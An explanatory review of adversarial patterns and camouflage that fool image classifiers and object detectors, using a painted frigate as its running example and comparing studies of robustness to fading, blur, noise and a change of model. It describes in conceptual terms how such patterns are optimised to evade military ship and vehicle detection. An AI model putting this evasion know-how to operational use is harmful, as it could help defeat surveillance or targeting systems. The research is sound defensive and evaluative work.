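# Robustness of adversarial patterns to degradation and to a change of classifier, and how to measure it

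## Adversarial patterns and how they are tested

An adversarial pattern is a visible design, painted, printed or worn, that makes an image classifier or object detector err about the object carrying it. The idea dates from 2013, when two research groups independently found how to compute small changes to an input that make a neural network return a wrong answer. Those first changes existed only in image files, and physical versions came later. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists early physical examples, including printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road sign classifier.

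The running example is a frigate that a navy paints with a pattern that makes a ship classifier return "civilian". The pattern works when the paint is fresh, but it may stop working after a year of salt and sun has faded the colours. Even with fresh paint, it may also fail if the photograph goes to a different classifier from the one the designers used. The example is based on the work of a Norwegian group. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) overlaid computed patterns on parts of ships in images, without painting a real ship, and found them very effective against the classifier used to make them.

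### What a classifier and a detector return

A classifier takes a whole image and returns one confidence for each class it has learned. Its last step, softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A ship classifier with two classes might return 0.97 for military and 0.03 for civilian, and the pattern on the frigate succeeds when it makes the civilian confidence the larger of the two. A network can return 0.99 for the wrong class, because these confidences are not measured probabilities of being right. A good adversarial pattern causes such confident errors.

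A detector also has to find the objects, so it returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. *You Only Look Once* (2015) describes the first detector in the widely used YOLO family. It divides the image into a grid, and each cell predicts several boxes. Each box consists of five numbers: two for its position, two for its size, and a confidence that the box holds an object and fits it well. The cell also predicts class probabilities, which are multiplied by the box confidence to give the final score. Most of the boxes are useless, so the user sets a confidence threshold and discards those below it. A pattern can therefore hide an object from the detector by lowering the box's score below the threshold, for example from 0.6 to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

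Image classifiers and object detectors are closely related. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built the pedestrian detectors in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* on networks that others had already trained to classify images. Findings about classifiers are therefore relevant to detectors, but a pattern that changes a classifier's label does not necessarily stop a detector from drawing a box around the object.

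### Average precision and miss rate

Scoring a detector begins with matching its boxes to the real objects. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Most of the studies here count a box as correct if its IoU with a real object is at least 0.5.

Suppose a set of photographs shows four ships and the detector returns five boxes. The table lists the boxes from highest to lowest confidence. In each row, precision is the share of boxes so far that match a ship, and recall is the share of the four ships found so far.

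| Box | Confidence | Matches a ship? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The raw curve zigzags, as the fourth column does, so the convention is to replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that or any higher recall level. In the example, the curve then has height 1 over the first two quarters of the recall axis, 0.75 over the third, and 0 over the last, because no box matched the fourth ship. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

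*A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) calls this the all-point version. An older version averages the precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels and gives 0.68 here. The gap can be wider. In a worked example with 24 boxes, *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) reports 24.56% from one version and 26.84% from the other. Two published AP values are comparable only if they were computed with the same version and the same IoU criterion.

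Miss rate is simpler. It is the share of real objects that no box matches, counting only boxes that survive a fixed confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, boxes A to D survive, the detector has found three of the four ships, and the miss rate is 25%. At 0.75, only A and B survive, and the miss rate is 50%. The threshold is part of the result, so *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, evaluates at four thresholds (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75). Some pedestrian research instead uses the "log-average miss rate", a different quantity that Feifel and colleagues describe as a combination of the miss rates at nine settings.

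Suppose the ships are now painted with a pattern that lowers the confidences of the three correct boxes, A, B and D, to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and leaves those of the two false boxes unchanged. At the threshold of 0.5, the detector now reports none of the real ships, so the miss rate rises from 25% to 100%. AP falls only from 0.69 to 0.56, because it depends on the order of the boxes rather than their confidence values, and the only change in the order is that the false box C has moved to the top.

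### How designers compute a pattern

Because a neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, the designer of a pattern can calculate, for each pixel of a picture, whether a slightly lighter or darker value would raise or lower the "civilian" confidence. This set of directions is the gradient. The designer changes the pattern a little in the direction that helps, recalculates, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method, one of the first techniques of this kind, takes a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and brings the result back within a permitted range after each one. The network that supplies the gradients is called the source model.

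The other common method is to train a second network, a generator, to produce the pattern. Aurdal and colleagues first trained a network to separate military from civilian ships, then used that network to train the generator. In the group's later work, the classifier stays frozen while the generator is trained to make it err more often. With either method, the finished pattern may depend on some peculiarity of the one network the designers optimised it against.

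An adversarial pattern can take three forms. The oldest is a faint perturbation, which changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. It works well on digital images, but *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a study of attacks on face recognition, describes the method as notoriously hard to carry over to physical objects because it needs precise control of the input. That control isn't available when the input is a camera image of a hull.

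A patch is a strong, visible, localised design, such as a sticker or a printed panel, that can survive considerable distortion from the lens and lighting. However, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) notes that a patch on a flat surface works only from certain viewpoints. Adversarial camouflage spreads the design over part or all of the object's surface, so that some of it faces the camera from most directions. The two categories overlap. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) distinguishes between optimising an object's overall texture and optimising a specific region. The frigate patterns, which cover a marked-out area of the ship, share features of both categories but are classed here as camouflage.

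Designers of patches and camouflage usually optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random changes of scale, angle and lighting, a method called expectation over transformation.

### What can change in the target model

The target model is the network used to test the finished pattern. It may be the source model or a network with a different architecture, different training data, or both.

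Depth, the number of layers an image passes through, is the easiest aspect of a network's construction to vary. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. This made very deep networks trainable. The family comes in set sizes, named for their number of layers. ResNet-18 needs 1.8 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and ResNet-101 needs 7.6 billion.

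Comparing ResNets of different depths does not always isolate the effect of depth, because ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 consist of two-layer blocks, while the versions from ResNet-50 upwards consist of three-layer blocks. A comparison of ResNet-18 with ResNet-101 therefore changes the type of block as well as the number of layers. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 differ only in how often one type of block repeats (6 times in ResNet-50 and 23 times in ResNet-101).

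Two classifiers with the same architecture, such as two copies of ResNet-18, have different weights if they are trained on different photographs, and they may place the boundary between military and civilian vessels differently. *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) uses one set of classifiers trained on 3,600 images of frigates and cruise ships and another trained on 93,000 images of many kinds of vessel.

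Tests are classified by whether the target model shares the source model's architecture and training data. A white-box test uses the source model itself. A grey-box test uses a model that shares either the architecture or the training data, but not both, and a black-box test uses a model that shares neither. If the source model is a ResNet-18 trained on the 93,000 images, then a ResNet-50 trained on the same images is a grey-box target, and so is a ResNet-18 trained on the 3,600. A ResNet-50 trained on the 3,600 images is a black-box target. Because a difference in depth counts as a difference in architecture, the term "black-box" somewhat overstates the difference between these two models, which are both ResNets that learned to recognise frigates from overlapping data.

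NIST defines the same three words differently, according to the attacker's knowledge. In its black-box setting, an attacker may send images to the target model and use the outputs to improve the attack, whereas in this reference a black-box pattern is finished before it is tried on the target model. The difference matters when comparing results, because feedback from the target makes the attack easier.

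### Two separate questions

Degradation is any change between the designed pattern and what the model receives, such as fading, blur, noise, a colour shift or errors in hand painting. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) names three steps at which a design moves into the real world: printing, placement and recapture by a camera. Each step can alter the design, so a new camera is a source of degradation under this definition, even if it comes in the same device as a new classifier.

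When the model is changed, the same picture is processed by a different network. The Norwegian group studied degradation and a change of model in separate papers. *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, 2020) degraded the patterns and kept the same classifier, while the paper with the two training sets changed the classifier and left the patterns undegraded.

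Testing wear and a change of classifier separately isolates the effect of each, but a real frigate would face both at once. If, for example, the fresh pattern fooled the source model on 90% of photographs, the worn pattern fooled it on 60%, and the fresh pattern fooled another classifier on 40%, we would still have to test the worn pattern on the other classifier to know how well it works there. The losses might add up, or the part of the design that fades first might be the part that only the source model responded to, in which case wear would barely lower the success rate on the other classifier.

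### Where the tests take place

Most tests are digital. The experimenter inserts the pattern into photographs, or wraps it around a computer model of the object and renders the scene. These tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they allow exact control because the same photograph can be shown with the adversarial pattern, with no pattern (the clean baseline) and with an unoptimised control pattern. They leave out everything that happens between the file and the camera. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for relying on digital evaluation and for physical tests that show only isolated successes. Its own test falls between digital and fully physical testing, using life-size cardboard figures and patches displayed on a digital screen in a laboratory with controlled lighting. *AdvScene* (2026) likewise finds that evaluation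 has lagged behind the design of attacks.

Tests on scale models add real materials, light and lenses. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) applied its camouflage to a 1:18 model car with printed film. *R-PGA* (2026) compared six camouflages on a 1:24 car, using about 1,200 photographs of each, taken from all sides and under three levels of light. The detector, YOLOv3, reached an average AP of 0.91 on the plain car and between 0.28 and 0.83 on the camouflaged ones. For one camouflage, low light alone removed most of the effect, raising AP from 0.23 in normal light to 0.82, while AP for the plain car barely changed. The camera stood 20 to 50 centimetres away, which at this scale corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car, so the test does not show how a pattern would perform on a ship seen across kilometres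 of sea air.

Full-size tests are the most convincing but also the most laborious. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), a study of the camera systems of self-driving cars, tested printed camouflage on a real Audi. The experimenters photographed the car in normal paint, in a rival method's design and in their own. They then computed an attack success rate, here the share of vehicles that the system detected in normal paint but not under the camouflage. The normal paint is the clean baseline. The rival design cannot serve as a control pattern because it was also optimised, so the comparison shows which camouflage works better but not how well an arbitrary bold print would have worked on the same car.

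## Three views on whether the effect lasts

Researchers have argued since 2017 about whether an adversarial pattern keeps working outside the conditions it was designed for. Some think the effect is brittle, and that distance, angle, light, wear and a different network each weaken it. Others reply that designers can optimise a pattern to withstand these changes, and that the early failures show only that nobody had tried to do so. A third group thinks most published results can't settle the question, because the tests lack control patterns, independent target models or enough images.

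### The case that the effect is brittle

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records the sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a pattern which works at only one distance would fool the classifier in a few video frames, and that a simple majority vote over the frames would correct the error. Earlier physical tests had used a single close-up photograph of each altered image, so they could not reveal this dependence on distance.

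The group took 180 photographs of stop signs. It computed adversarial changes for 100 of them using the YOLO detector as the source model, and for another 30 using a separate traffic sign classifier. It tried three methods: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS, an older optimisation technique that usually makes smaller changes. The group then printed the altered and unaltered signs on A4 paper, photographed each print from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on every photograph.

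| Source model | Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (100 signs) | unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| | fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| | iterative | 29% | 27% |
| | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier (30 signs) | unaltered | 67% | 30% |
| | fast gradient sign | 47% | 7% |
| | iterative | 40% | 20% |
| | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

At 0.5 metres, the iterative method more than halved YOLO's detection rate. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, but YOLO also missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the pattern had few detections to prevent. The group therefore also reported a destruction rate, the share of altered signs that stop being adversarial once printed and photographed. For the iterative method, this rose from 32% at 0.5 metres (consistent with 21 of 65 signs) to 86% at 1.5 metres (consistent with 24 of 28), so YOLO's missed detections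 at a distance do not fully explain the loss of effect.

The signs made against the classifier with the fast gradient sign method worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found about 2 of the 30, compared with 9 of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarser texture of these patterns, which a camera can still resolve at a distance. Their data therefore support the claim that a pattern has a working distance, which is weaker than the claim that distance always destroys it. These signs also fooled a network that was not used to design them, although nine signs is a very small sample.

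In a road test, the researchers fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and otherwise read it correctly. The researchers acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was weak because it was spread over all the detector's outputs, including the box coordinates. They left open whether anyone could build a pattern that works under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

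Three months later the same four researchers tested the work of Evtimov and colleagues, who had used stickers and posters to make stop signs that fooled a classifier. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They suspected that the original test had been too easy, since Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it, which removes much of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find its own box, and the box rarely fits exactly, so the pattern reaches the classification step shifted and rescaled. The researchers claimed only that nobody had yet shown that such patterns could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune.

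Later experiments also tested light and colour. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, placed a printed patch in a fixed indoor scene and found that it stopped working when the image was overexposed. It still worked when rotated by up to 40 degrees about two axes, but failed beyond 20 degrees about the third, even though its designers had included rotation in the optimisation. The detector's mean AP was 0.40 when a lamp changed the colour of the light, but 0.14 when the same change was imitated digitally, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's strength. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports a similar gap for printing. YOLOv3's average confidence on objects with printed patches was 0.88, close to the 0.96 for the same kinds of object with no patch.

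### The case that designers can optimise for robustness

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the four stop-sign researchers, soon answered their own question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each film. For a candidate pattern, they found the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave to any box in each frame, averaged these scores over the frames of 12 films, and adjusted the pattern to lower the average. This method resembles expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had applied to classifiers, but it uses recorded views instead of random distortions.

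Faster R-CNN detected the unaltered sign in all 110 frames, but detected the sign with the best digital pattern in only one. It also missed the sign with that pattern in all 25 frames from films kept aside for testing. Blurring the images by halving their resolution and enlarging them again restored detection in only seven more of the 110 frames. The same blur completely defeated patterns computed for a single image. Lu and colleagues suggested that tiny changes work by accumulating small numerical effects, which any disturbance upsets. They suggested that bold designs survive better because they exploit the network's recognition of shapes.

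The results with printed signs were weaker. Two of the three designs made little difference, but the most extreme one clearly worked. Faster R-CNN detected it in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for an ordinary sign nearby. The ordinary sign was 20 inches across and the altered one 30, so the comparison probably understates the effect. The best digital design also transferred poorly to YOLO, which still detected it in 21 of the 25 test frames.

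Two papers from 2018 strengthened the case on real objects. *ShapeShifter* describes an attack on Faster R-CNN that used conspicuously altered stop signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* describes posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles.

The argument is that a designer who knows why a pattern fails can account for that cause in the optimisation. Distance, for example, blends neighbouring colours and wipes out fine detail, so *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds patches from larger areas of uniform colour. Unrealistic computer graphics are another cause. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) took an earlier car camouflage from the simple renderer used to design it and tested it in a realistic simulator. YOLOv3's AP rose from 0.52 to 0.92, because reflections on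 the bodywork hid much of the design. With their own camouflage, which they optimised using a renderer that reproduces such effects, AP rose only from 0.01 to 0.07. They claim that their camouflage works across vehicles, detectors and tasks, and in the real world.

Two papers from 2026 make stronger claims. *R-PGA* attributes the failures of earlier camouflage to poor simulation and to optimising for average performance, which allows the pattern to fail badly in a few viewing conditions. Its method concentrates on the worst conditions, which lowered the average AP across six detectors from 0.097 to 0.068. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* claims a drop of at least 47.1% in AP on detectors not used to design the camouflage, and a clear loss of detection confidence when the designs were projected onto physical models.

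Supporters of this view can accept that patterns lose some of their effect in the real world. *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches, shows that patches work less well when photographed, but that digital and physical results correlate. A designer can therefore use digital tests to choose between patterns, even if the tests overstate how well each pattern will work.

A weakness of the argument is that optimisation covers only the conditions the designer thought of and simulated well. The camouflage of Suryanto and colleagues reduced YOLOv3's AP to 0.09 on their 1:10 model car, but only to 0.33 in the tests in *R-PGA*, which used a 1:24 car and varied the lighting. The cars and camera set-ups differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to lighting, but the robustness claimed by one laboratory held only partly in another's tests.

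### The case that the figures cannot decide

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, examined seven papers on hats, clothing and eyewear meant to defeat recognition systems. Six of the papers disclosed the number of people who wore the items, which ranged from one to ten. Many of the wearers were the researchers or their colleagues. Albert and Delano's team also pointed out that unsuccessful attacks may be hard to publish, which would make the patterns seem more effective than they are.

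Missing controls are a separate problem. For digital attacks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends trying at least 10,000 random noise samples per image and checking that they succeed less often than the optimised attack. The equivalent for a painted object is a control pattern. Suryanto and colleagues included two in their simulations, a random texture and a simple camouflage print. The table gives the AP for cars on four of their six detectors. YOLOv3 is the source model.

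| Detector | Plain car | Random texture | Simple camouflage | Optimised camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| YOLOv7 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| PVT | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The optimised design beats both controls on every detector, so the optimisation had an effect. But the simple camouflage alone produced between 40% and 57% of the drop. With only the plain car as a control, the whole drop would have been attributed to the optimisation. The researchers' own test on a model car has only that control, as does the test in *R-PGA*.

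Many target models described as black-box are also not fully independent of the source model. The six detectors in the main digital test of *R-PGA* were all trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. The paper calls five of them black-box targets, but the shared training data makes them grey-box. The same camouflage lowered AP much less on two larger models, from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP. The physical test used only the source model, so it did not measure transfer to other models on a real object.

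These objections also apply to the evidence for brittleness. The stop-sign test with the classifier had only nine usable signs at the longer distance, and Schack and colleagues used only one indoor scene. They also describe their patches as not transferable, but they tested each patch only on the type of detector used to make it.

### Detecting the pattern itself

A pattern that fools every ship classifier may still fail to protect a frigate, because the defender can train another network to detect the pattern. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) took ten patches from two earlier papers, pasted them into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Van Etten concludes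 in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, on his organisation's website, that if a defender can spot such patches so easily, it hardly matters whether they confuse an aircraft detector.

However, training and testing used the same ten patches, and a navy would presumably use a new one. Van Etten's second experiment comes closer to this. He made 24 patches of varying size and opacity to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's mean F1 from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector's mean F1 over all 24 was 0.68, about 24% higher than the vehicle detector's score on bare vehicles.

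The patch detector's average F1 was 0.64 on the 14 patches it had not been trained on, compared with 0.75 on the ten it had. Many of the 14 were close variants of the ten, so this was an easy test of whether it could detect unfamiliar designs. It performed very poorly on two black and white patches, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12, and one of these also hid vehicles better than any other patch. Van Etten suspects that the two differed too much from the training patches, but does not establish how varied a training set the defender would need.

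He also found that larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, with correlations of 0.83 for size and 0.76 for opacity, but were themselves easier to find. A low-opacity patch looks somewhat like faded paint, so fading might both weaken a pattern and make it less conspicuous. He did not test this, because he optimised each patch at its own opacity instead of fading a finished one.

### Where the views part

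The parties disagree first about which degradations matter. The stop-sign tests varied mainly distance, and Schack and colleagues found that light had large effects, but the frigate's main problem is ageing paint. A pattern might survive a uniform loss of colour and still fail when rust or careless repainting breaks up its edges.

They also disagree about how far optimisation can help. Supporters of the approach expect a pattern to survive fading if the designer included fading in the optimisation. Those who think the effect is brittle expect the pattern to fail under some other kind of wear the designer left out. A fair test therefore has to include some degradations the designer did not simulate.

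An adversarial pattern can keep part of its effect on a real object. On the 1:10 model car, the camouflage of Suryanto and colleagues lowered YOLOv7's AP from 0.95 to 0.49. One side can call this successful transfer, while the other can object that the detector still half works. Full-size tests, such as the one on the printed Audi, are rarer.

It is harder to tell whether depth or training data matters more, because YOLOv3 and YOLOv7 differ in many ways, unlike the Norwegian group's ship classifiers. Even when the models compared have fewer differences, a drop in the target model's accuracy measures transfer only if a control pattern on the same ships causes a smaller drop.

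## Which kinds of degradation weaken a pattern

The most direct evidence on wear comes from work on the Norwegian frigates. In April 2020, Løkken and colleagues degraded their patterns in various ways and tested the resulting images on the classifier that the fresh patterns had fooled. The abstract reports that the classifier became harder to fool as the degradation increased, but it does not name the kinds of degradation or give any success rates.

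In the introduction to the group's next paper, from September 2020, Løkken and colleagues write in one sentence that the patterns were more robust to added noise or clutter than to loss of contrast or resolution. They give no figures with it, so the gap could be wide or narrow. The ranking also depends on how much of each degradation is applied, since heavy noise can do more harm than slight fading. A fair comparison requires the experimenter to decide first what counts as an equal amount of each, and Løkken and colleagues do not explain in that sentence how they did this.

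### Fading

Paint that loses pigment to sun and salt becomes more uniform. A simple model moves every shade towards the mean shade of the pattern:

P' = m + a(P − m)

Here P is the original shade of a point, from 0 for black to 1 for white, P' is the faded shade, m is the mean shade, and a is the share of the contrast that remains. Suppose the frigate has dark stripes of shade 0.2 and equally wide light stripes of shade 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the contrast between the stripes is 0.6. If a is 0.5, the stripes fade to 0.35 and 0.65, and the contrast halves to 0.3.

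Real paint may fade towards some other shade. If it turns chalky, we can replace m with 1, for white. The stripes then become 0.6 and 0.9, and the contrast is again 0.3. Haze between the ship and the camera has a similar effect, because it mixes every shade with the brightness of the haze, and the value of a falls as the distance grows. The model assumes that all pigments fade at the same rate, which is unlikely on a real hull.

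The September paper already includes a slight fade. To imitate paint, Løkken and colleagues laid each pattern over the photograph at 90% opacity, so every pixel kept 10% of the ship's original shade. On a hull of uniform colour, this is the same as a fade with a = 0.9. They also blurred the border of the painted area, but not the lines inside it.

Van Etten tested much lower opacities in his drone photographs of vehicles. His patches also varied in size, so his overall correlation between opacity and effectiveness does not isolate the effect of opacity. Nine of the 24 patches had the same relative size, which allows a cleaner comparison. The table gives the vehicle detector's mean F1 score, where a lower score means a more effective patch.

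| Opacity of the patch | Mean F1 of the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| no patch | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 (two patches) | 0.29 and 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 (two patches) | 0.28 and 0.25 |

The patch at 0.4 opacity lowered the score by 0.19, while the two opaque patches lowered it by 0.27 and 0.30, so it had about two thirds of their effect at less than half their opacity. If faded paint behaved the same way, a pattern that lost half its contrast would lose much less than half its effect.

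That is probably too optimistic for a real ship, because Van Etten did not fade finished patches, and the optimisation could compensate for weak contrast with a different design. The nine patches also differ in other ways, since some are grey and others coloured.

### Loss of resolution

Lowering an image's resolution replaces fine detail with local averages. In the simplest model, each block of 8 by 8 pixels takes its mean shade. Stripes at least 16 pixels wide keep their full contrast of 0.6, because every stripe contains at least one whole block wherever the grid of blocks falls. Stripes 4 pixels wide disappear, because every block covers equal areas of dark and light and averages 0.5. Stripes exactly 8 pixels wide survive if their edges line up with the grid, but disappear if the grid is shifted by 4 pixels.

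Loss of resolution therefore acts like a threshold, removing stripes below a certain width, whereas fading reduces the contrast of all stripes by the same proportion.

A stripe spans fewer pixels at greater distances. If each pixel of a camera covers an angle of 0.1 milliradians, it covers half a metre of hull at 5 kilometres, so a stripe one metre wide spans two pixels. At 20 kilometres, each pixel covers two metres and averages a dark stripe with a light one. Resizing the image for the classifier may remove more detail, because ResNets commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. If a frigate 130 metres long fills the width of such an image, each pixel covers about 0.6 metres of the ship, however good the camera is.

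The designer can't adjust the pattern once it is on the ship. *AdvScene* notes that the effect of any patch, once in place, depends on distance, pose and apparent size. The patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, which have larger areas of uniform colour, were more robust than others to changes of scale, but remained sensitive to lighting and to the person's pose and position.

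In the Norwegian ranking, loss of resolution is one of the more harmful kinds of damage. If the block model is roughly right, either the group made the images coarse relative to the width of the main shapes, or the classifier was responding to finer detail in the patterns.

### Noise and clutter

Noise adds a random amount N to each pixel, giving P' = P + N. Suppose N has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent from one pixel to the next. The mean of n independent values has a standard deviation √n times smaller, so averaging a block of 8 by 8 pixels reduces the noise from 0.2 to 0.2 / 8 = 0.025. The same averaging leaves the contrast of a wide stripe at 0.6, so the ratio of contrast to noise rises from 3 to 24.

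A neural network does something similar. The first layer of a ResNet applies filters that each cover 7 by 7 pixels, and later layers combine the results over larger areas. A part of the network that responds to a wide stripe therefore draws on many pixels, and much of their independent noise cancels out.

Fading with a = 0.5 changes each pixel by 0.15, less than the typical change of 0.2 from the noise, but it halves the stripe's contrast, and averaging cannot restore that contrast. This may be why the frigate patterns withstood noise better than loss of contrast. Løkken and colleagues do not give this explanation, which is inferred from the arithmetic. It predicts that wide stripes should withstand noise better than narrow ones with the same contrast, which could be tested.

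The explanation works less well for clutter. Rust, dirt and rigging affect neighbouring pixels together, so there are fewer independent values to average. If the noise comes in blotches of 4 by 4 pixels, an aligned block of 8 by 8 pixels contains only four blotches, and averaging reduces the noise from 0.2 to 0.1 instead of 0.025. Blotches as large as the block do not average out. The patterns may have withstood clutter for a different reason, for example because it covered only part of the design and left the rest at full contrast. The sentence in the September paper does not define clutter, so it is unclear whether the result applies to rust.

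On a real ship, the two kinds of damage also compound. The paint fades before the camera adds its noise, so in the example the pattern's contrast after averaging falls from 24 times the noise to 12 times. An experimenter can miss this effect in a digital test by adding noise to the image before lowering the contrast of the whole image. The pattern's contrast and the noise then shrink by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 24.

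Noise can even appear to strengthen a pattern. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) took patches that other researchers had optimised against three older classifiers, including ResNet-18. They pasted the patches into photographs and tested ten classifiers, with and without noise over the whole image. The table shows four of the ten. One of these, ViT-B/16, is a transformer, a different type of network from the other three.

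| Classifier | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch | Accuracy, patch and Gaussian noise | Attack success, patch | Attack success, patch and Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 29.8% | 3.4% | 46.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7% | 60.9% | 19.7% | 7.0% | 27.7% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 46.5% | 6.9% | 11.7% | 39.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that tests without noise understate the danger of patches. The accuracy figures do not establish this, because they include no results for noisy images without a patch. Noise alone makes classifiers err, so some of the fall in ResNet-18's accuracy from 29.8% to 3.4% would have happened without the patch.

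The success rates are better evidence. The patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 22 percentage points but had a success rate of only 7%, so this rate can't include every error. It presumably includes only the images that the classifier assigned to the class the patch's designers chose. Noise alone would seldom produce that class, so the rise from 7% to 27.7% suggests that the noise helped the patches.

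This may be because the noise hid the object more than the patch. A bold patch has large shapes and strong contrast, while recognizing the photographed object may depend on fine texture that noise obscures. In the Norwegian test, by contrast, Løkken and colleagues degraded the patterns. Camera noise covers the whole picture, so it could weaken the classifier's evidence for a frigate at least as much as it weakens the painted design.

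### Why faint perturbations show a different ranking

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested how well faint perturbations survive various changes to the image, and their ranking differs from the Norwegian one. They had found that many altered images still fooled an ImageNet classifier when it saw them through a mobile phone camera. To find out which changes mattered, they also applied several digital transformations separately and calculated a destruction rate for each, the measure that Lu and colleagues later used for printed stop signs. The formula is:

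d = Σ cₖ eₖ rₖ / Σ cₖ eₖ

The sums run over all test images. For image k, cₖ is 1 if the network classifies the clean image correctly, eₖ is 1 if it misclassifies the altered image, and rₖ is 1 if it classifies the altered image correctly after the transformation. Each is 0 otherwise. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, the perturbation makes it misclassify 600 of those 900, and blurring restores the correct classification for 150 of those 600, then the destruction rate of the blur is 150 / 600, or 25%.

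Kurakin and colleagues compared three ways of computing the perturbation: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and a second iterative method that steers the network towards the class to which it assigns the lowest probability. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the first two methods and fewer than 20% of those from the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80 or 90% for the iterative methods. The fast method produced the most robust images. The researchers suggested that iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which are easier to destroy.

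Loss of fine detail was therefore harmful in both studies. Noise was among the most harmful changes for the faint perturbations but among the less harmful for the frigate patterns, and the reverse was true of contrast.

The scale of the design may explain the result for noise. In these experiments, the perturbation could change a pixel by at most 16 out of 255, or about 0.06 on the scale used for the stripes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is more than three times as large. A faint perturbation also tends to change direction over short distances. If the direction were random at each pixel, averaging a block of 8 by 8 pixels would reduce the perturbation from 0.06 to about 0.008. The averaging would remove the perturbation as effectively as it removes the noise, but the wide stripe would keep all its contrast.

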